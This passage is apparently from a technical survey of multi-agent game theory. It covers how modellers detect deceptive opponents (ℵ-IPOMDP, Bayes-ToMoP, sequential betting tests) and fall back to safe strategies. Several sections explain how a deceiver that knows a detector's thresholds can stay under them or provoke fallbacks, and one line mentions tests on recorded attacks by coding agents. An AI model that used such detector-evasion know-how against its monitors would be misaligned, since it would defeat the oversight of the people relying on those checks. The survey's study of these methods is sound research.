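1. The player secretly draws a threshold between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. After each practice game, the player updates a score that measures the evidence that the strategy's chance of winning is above the target.
3. The score has a cap. When new evidence would push it past the cap, the excess goes into a separate total, which can grow by at most ε per game.
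4. The player selects the strategy when this total passes the secret threshold.

The opponent may be able to calculate the total, but it doesn't know the threshold. No matter when it fixes its weakness, the total is expected to grow by at most ε afterwards, so the chance of a wrong selection is at most ε.

Hiding the stopping time requires many more games. If the strategy starts Δ above a target of q, the number of practice games needed is proportional to

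q(1 − q) ÷ (εΔ²)

If the player knew that the opponent would never change, log(1/ε) could replace 1/ε. With a target of 60%, a strategy that starts at 80% and an ε of 5%, the formulas give 120 games for an opponent that might adapt and 18 for one known to be fixed, ignoring constant factors. With an ε of 1%, they give 600 and 28. If the player doesn't know whether the opponent will adapt, no rule can improve on the 1/ε growth, even if the opponent never adapts, because the player has to guard against it.

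The weakness must also last long enough for the player to verify it. In the example with an ε of 5%, this means the opponent must not reduce the strategy's chance of winning by more than about 0.2 ÷ 120 per game, again ignoring constants. No rule can reliably find a strategy that still works against an opponent that learns faster than this.

A player with several strategies to choose from can screen them with a quick check and run the full test only on the first that passes. Lyu and Xu tried this on recorded attacks by coding agents and on rock-paper-scissors matches between people and an adaptive program.

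A deceiver can exploit a predictable switch to greedy play in the same way. CS-RNR's checkpoints come at fixed times, so an opponent who knows the method can work out when its play might change. The certificate limits how much the opponent can gain from this, and GSCU randomises its choice in every episode. A modeller that switches to a full best response as soon as its confidence passes a fixed level has neither protection.

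Lyu and Xu's guarantee depends on the opponent not knowing when practice ends, and it covers only the next game. It also assumes that once a strategy falls below the target, it stays there while the player keeps using it. The pool shark can tell that practice is over as soon as there is money on the table, so he can keep missing shots until then, no matter how long the free games last or how secretly the other player decides when to bet.

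## Detecting an opponent outside the model and responding to it

A modeller can detect that an opponent is outside its models without understanding the opponent's strategy. Similarly, someone who loses to a pool shark can notice losing far more money than expected without ever working out the trick. The modeller checks whether the opponent's behaviour fits any of its models, and stops relying on them if none fits.

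Alon and colleagues built a detector of this kind for the receiver in the ultimatum game, whose list of sender types leaves out the deceiver. They call the resulting agent ℵ-IPOMDP. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and an IPOMDP is a planning model in which agents hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.) After every round, the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the opponent's actions so far are typical of each type on its list.
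2. It checks whether its own total reward is typical of what it would have earned from each type.
3. It rejects any type that fails either check, and never reinstates it.
4. If it has rejected every type, it drops its model and switches to a fallback strategy.

A sequence can be atypical even when it is as probable as any other. A random sender is as likely to make the deceiver's eleven low offers in a row as any other sequence of that length, but nearly all the sequences it produces mix high and low offers.

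Alon and colleagues describe two versions of the action check. One compares each action's observed frequency with its probability under the type, and allows a gap of up to δ times that probability. This suits types that choose independently in every round, but it is too strict in short games. If δ is below 1, a random sender passes only if all 11 possible offers appear at least once, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand 12-round games. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the round.

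The other version handles types that react to what has happened so far. The agent simulates many sequences from the type, compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well as the simulated ones. For example, repeated offers compress better than random ones, so the agent can tell that an opponent who keeps repeating an offer is not choosing at random.

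### The generous first offer again

The reward check alone is enough to catch the simple version of the trick, in which the sender offers 0.5 once and 0.1 from then on. Suppose the receiver rejects a type when the total reward falls outside the middle 90% of what that type would have paid. A threshold sender opens with 0.5 or more less than 1% of the time, so both threshold types fail in the first round for paying too much. The random type fails in the fourth for paying too little:

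| Round | Offer | Total received | Chance that a random sender would have paid this little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.4% |

The receiver has now rejected all three types. If it could reinstate them, a total of 0.8 after four rounds might again be consistent with a threshold sender, and the deceiver could escape detection by resembling different types at different times.

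In this game, the receiver falls back on a grim trigger and refuses every later offer. This cuts the sender's payoff from 10.4 units to 3.2, but it also cuts the receiver's from 1.6 to 0.8. The detector therefore helps the receiver only if the threat of refusal changes what the sender does.

### When the deceiver knows the detector

The deceiver in the simulations can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. It still imitates a random sender, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well, and it pays enough to keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With the limits from the example, staying within the range for all 12 rounds would take about 4.2 units. The least the sender has to pay is about 3.8, because it can offer nothing in the last round, when the receiver can no longer retaliate.

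In the settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the detector reduced the sender's earnings relative to the receiver's by more than 40%. But this ratio can fall even when the receiver is worse off. In the four-round example, it falls from 6.5 to 4, nearly 40%, while the receiver's earnings halve. In the simulations, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no detector, while others left it about the same. The sender that wanted to keep at least half of each unit stopped making acceptable offers unless the settings were loose, because imitating a random sender closely was no longer worthwhile.

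Strict settings do the most harm when the sender really is random. One illustrated setting accepts only totals in the middle 40% of the expected range. As the algorithm is written, a random sender then has a 55% chance of failing after its first offer, and must pass the same check in every later round. Once it fails, each refusal only costs the receiver money. Across a grid of 25 settings, Alon and colleagues found none that was best against all the senders.

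A mismatch between an opponent's behaviour and the model can also have an innocent cause, such as an inaccurate model or a partner who is more generous than expected. These possibilities are a reason to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence. The generous partner is a difficult case because the generosity may be genuine or bait for a later betrayal.

### Watching the win rate

A simpler detection method monitors only the results. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) tested a program called Bayes-ToMoP on grid games. The program starts with a library of opponent policies and a prepared response to each. It also keeps a second belief, about which policy the opponent expects it to use, and uses this to predict the opponent's response and prepare a counter.

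The program gives this prediction more weight while its win rate is rising and less when the win rate falls. If the win rate drops to a threshold, the program stops modelling the opponent as one that reasons about it. If the win rate over the last h games is below the threshold, the program classifies the opponent's policy as missing from its library and starts learning a new response.

In a simple football game, the program with the second belief won 99.8% of the time against an opponent that inferred its policy and responded to it. A program without the second belief won 49.8%. Against an opponent that switched at random among fixed policies, the second belief lowered the win rate slightly, from 99.4% to 98.2%. It also gave the program no advantage over a copy of itself.

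Yang and colleagues chose the memory length h by experiment, and the alarm has no guaranteed error rate. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the program really wins 80% of its games against a known opponent:

| Games remembered | Chance of a false alarm at any one check | Games until the average crosses the threshold if the true win rate drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.7% | About 7 |
| 100 | 0.6% | About 34 |

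The program checks after every game, so in a long enough match a false alarm is almost certain with either memory. A deceiver that knows the threshold can also win nearly 30% of the games indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated checks by turning the test into a series of bets. The modeller starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the opponent is behaving normally, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. An alarm set to go off at 20 units therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole match. The confidence sequences in CS-RNR, the poker method from the previous section, belong to the same family.

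Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, use such a test to enforce agreements. Each player agrees to randomise in a certain way, but the others see only the resulting actions. They compare this to anti-doping programmes, which sanction an athlete when a long record of blood tests becomes too improbable for someone who is clean. The bettor's money after each round is the product, over all rounds so far, of

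(smoothed past frequency of the action) ÷ (agreed probability of the action)

where the smoothed frequency is (times played before + 1) ÷ (rounds before + number of possible actions).

If "random sender" is the behaviour being tested, the simple deceiver's first offer leaves the money at 1. Its repeated offers of 0.1 then raise the money to 3.7 after four rounds, 10.7 after five and 36.9 after six, so the alarm goes off in round 6. The reward check rejected the random type in round 4, but over 12 rounds it would also reject a genuine random sender about 30% of the time.

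### Testing payoffs instead of frequencies

A frequency test misses patterns in the order of play. A deceiver who alternates tails and heads plays each exactly half the time, but beats a count-based learner in every round.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, bet on payoffs instead. Normal behaviour in their main test means that the players are at some equilibrium, which the observer doesn't have to know. For every player and every alternative action, the test multiplies the money in each round by

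1 − λ × (payoff received − payoff the alternative would have earned)

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At equilibrium no alternative is better on average, so the money is not expected to grow. To keep the chance of any false alarm below α, the threshold is the total number of alternatives divided by α. In matching pennies each player has two, so the threshold is 80 when α is 5%.

With λ at 0.2, this test detects the alternating deceiver after about 50 rounds, because always showing heads would have won half of them. The alarm can also go off when neither player is deceptive. If the modeller tosses a fair coin against the player who shows heads 70% of the time, it goes off after about 145 rounds, which indicates that the modeller is missing a chance to profit.

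The best λ depends on the size of the deviation, which the observer usually doesn't know, so Gauthier and colleagues average over all values of λ. Their general upper bound on the expected detection time for this example is about 2,300 rounds. The bound grows roughly with the inverse square of the deviation, so it is about four times as high for a deviation half as large. In games with many actions, the observer can instead limit the expected share of flagged deviations that are false alarms. This version detected deviations at least as early in all 300 runs of their first experiment.

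The test can miss exploitation because of how it measures payoffs. In the earlier game with Top and Bottom, the optimizer exploited a learner that had no regret at any point, so the bettor's money never rises above 1. A separate bet that compares Right with Mid only on the rounds when the learner played Right would raise an alarm within a few dozen of those rounds. Gauthier and colleagues also cover correlated equilibrium, which corresponds to this finer comparison.

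They test whether a player is following a specified policy in games that move through a series of states. A modeller could run one test for each type on its list, in place of ℵ-IPOMDP's percentile checks. An opponent whose type was on the list would then have only a small, known chance of ever being rejected.

| Method | What counts as normal | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ℵ-IPOMDP | Actions and rewards typical of at least one listed type | None over the whole match |
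| Bayes-ToMoP | A win rate above a threshold | None |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Some equilibrium, or a specified policy | Chance of any false alarm, or expected share of false alarms |
| Capitaine and colleagues, continuous test | The agreed mixture of actions | Chance of any false alarm over the whole match |
| Capitaine and colleagues, block test | The agreed mixture within each block | Chance of a false alarm in each block |

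The payoff test requires knowing what every alternative would have earned, which a folded hand in poker conceals. It also assumes that players choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. Gauthier and colleagues leave open how learning agents would respond to being detected.

### Saving up a good record

An opponent who changes on purpose can exploit a test that gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. Suppose a player has agreed to toss a fair coin, and the continuous test of Capitaine and colleagues raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches 20 times its starting amount. If the player shows only heads from the start, the test catches it after 8 rounds. If the player first tosses the coin honestly for 1,000 rounds, with equal numbers of heads and tails, it can then show about 120 heads in a row before the alarm. The honest rounds reduce the bettor's money, and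 they also mean that the later heads change the overall frequency less.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that the continuous test detects steady deviations, in which a player uses the wrong mixture from the start. For opponents who vary their play, they propose a block test, which compares frequencies with the agreement at the end of each block of rounds and then starts afresh, so compliance in earlier blocks can't offset later cheating. A player who cheats can therefore gain only a limited amount before the next check.

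False alarms accumulate under this method. If each block is 100 rounds long and the alarm goes off at 60 or more heads or tails, a player who honestly tosses a fair coin has a 5.7% chance of setting it off in each block, and will do so after about 18 blocks on average. Capitaine and colleagues prove that a wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability one, unless the agreement leaves too little randomness to misjudge. With long enough blocks, the punishment comes so late that it hardly affects the players' payoffs. But for two players with two actions each, and a tolerance of 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1, their proof requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds.

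### Falling back in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that judges its opponent model unreliable can switch to equilibrium play, which protects it even if it never identifies the deception.

Alon and colleagues tested this in the game with two hidden payoff tables. In that game, a level 2 column player sees through a level 1 row player's trick and wins 2 a round by answering with Right. Neither player learns its payoffs until the end, so only the action check can work. The row player notices that the column player behaves unlike any level 0 opponent, and switches to the row whose worst payoff is highest. Under Table 1 this row is Top, where the row player never loses. The column player's best reply is then Middle, which gives both players 0.

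Bayes-ToMoP instead learns a best response to the unfamiliar policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the opponent keeps this policy fixed while the program learns. A deceiver can meet this assumption until the program has learned a response, and then exploit that response.

### When playing safe wastes cooperation

In mixed-motive games, playing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff may give up most of what the players could earn together. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, a false alarm that leads to mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by 1 in every remaining round.

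An equilibrium strategy doesn't offer the same protection as in zero-sum games either. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that playing one makes sense only if the opponent plays the same equilibrium. They propose a restricted response with two settings. The modeller chooses the strategy that maximises

w × payoff against the predicted opponent + (1 − w) × payoff against an opponent who best-responds

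subject to a worst-case payoff no more than r below its maximin value. The weight w expresses trust in the prediction, and r is the safety margin. The restricted responses for zero-sum games have no separate limit of this kind, because there an opponent who best-responds is also the most damaging one.

A version of the stag hunt shows what the margin does. Hunting hare always pays 3, while hunting stag pays 4 if both players do it and 0 if only one does. The modeller predicts that the other player will hunt stag, and sets w to 0.8:

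| Safety margin r | How often the modeller hunts stag | Payoff if the prediction is right | Payoff if the other player best-responds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 33% | 3.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 75% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Always | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A margin of 1 is worse than no margin if the other player best-responds, because the modeller hunts stag too rarely to make cooperation worthwhile for that player. The modeller must risk at least 2.25 to secure cooperation. A modeller that tightens r a little after every alarm could therefore lose the cooperation and still be exposed to some loss.

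The margin can also give the modeller no protection. Damer and Gini describe games in which the opponent has a punishing move, which gives the modeller the same bad result whatever the modeller does. The ultimatum game has one, since the sender can always offer nothing. The receiver's maximin value is then 0, so every strategy meets the safety requirement and only w makes the modeller more cautious.

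*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses a different adjustment. In the version that suits a modeller, the opponent with probability ε tries to minimise the modeller's payoff and otherwise best-responds, while the modeller best-responds to this mixture. Raising ε after an alarm moves the modeller from ordinary equilibrium play towards its maximin strategy.

One example is a security game in which a defender protects one of three targets. The last column follows from the game's payoffs:

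| Chance ε that the attacker is hostile | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Defender's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 31% | 31% | 47% | 22% | −3.06 |
| 31% to 57% | 44% | 37% | 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 57% | 61% | 1% | 37% | −0.96 |

A cautious defender who considered only equilibria and maximin strategies would miss the middle row, which is neither. A "hostile" opponent need not be malicious. Ganzfried notes that it may simply value the outcomes differently or have computed a different equilibrium. The method doesn't provide a value for ε, and computing the strategy is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

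### Threats and shorter punishments

Unlike these cautious strategies, a threat to end cooperation is meant to stop the opponent from cheating in the first place. Suppose that in each round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns 2. If the other player detects cheating at once and defects for ever, the cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. That deters anyone who values each round at least half as much as the one before. Capitaine and colleagues derive a condition for deterrence that requires more patience when detection is slower. If detection takes ten rounds, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the opponent must value each round at least about 93% as much as the one before.

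Their theorem covers every agreement that gives each player at least as much as the punishment would. This includes very uneven agreements, so a player could use the same threat for extortion.

The threat works only on an opponent who knows about it and cares about later rounds. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the sender can predict how the receiver will react. A sender who knew less might set off the grim trigger by accident, and both players would then lose the rest of the game.

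Shorter punishments limit that damage. If a player catches one act of cheating in four and responds with five rounds of mutual defection, a cheater loses 1.25 on average for each gain of 1, with all rounds weighted equally. After a false alarm in round 20 of a 100-round match, each player then loses 5 instead of 80. Alon and colleagues also mention tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and a warning before any punishment, which requires some way to communicate.

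### Provoking the fallback

Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback is another pattern an opponent can manipulate. If deceivers know what triggers the fallback, they can trigger it whenever it benefits them.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who is losing to an accurate model could behave strangely until the modeller returned to equilibrium. This deception could at most remove the modeller's extra profit, because equilibrium play keeps the modeller's expected payoff at or above the game value.

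In a mixed-motive game, an opponent might deliberately provoke the fallback if it gives them a higher payoff than cooperation. Capitaine and colleagues require that punishment give no player more than cooperation does, so a player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to provoke it. The grim trigger in the ultimatum game meets this requirement easily, because a sender whose offers are all refused earns nothing.

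Chicken shows how a cautious fallback can break the rule. In Ganzfried's version, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first wins 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90% of the time and loses 0.1 a round on average. Once the modeller believes its opponent is more than 10% likely to be hostile, its safe strategy is to swerve every time. An opponent who pretends to be hostile can then go straight and win 1 every round.

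The modeller could remove this reward by threatening to go straight instead. A pretender would then do best to swerve and lose 1 a round, but an opponent who really is hostile would crash into the modeller every time.
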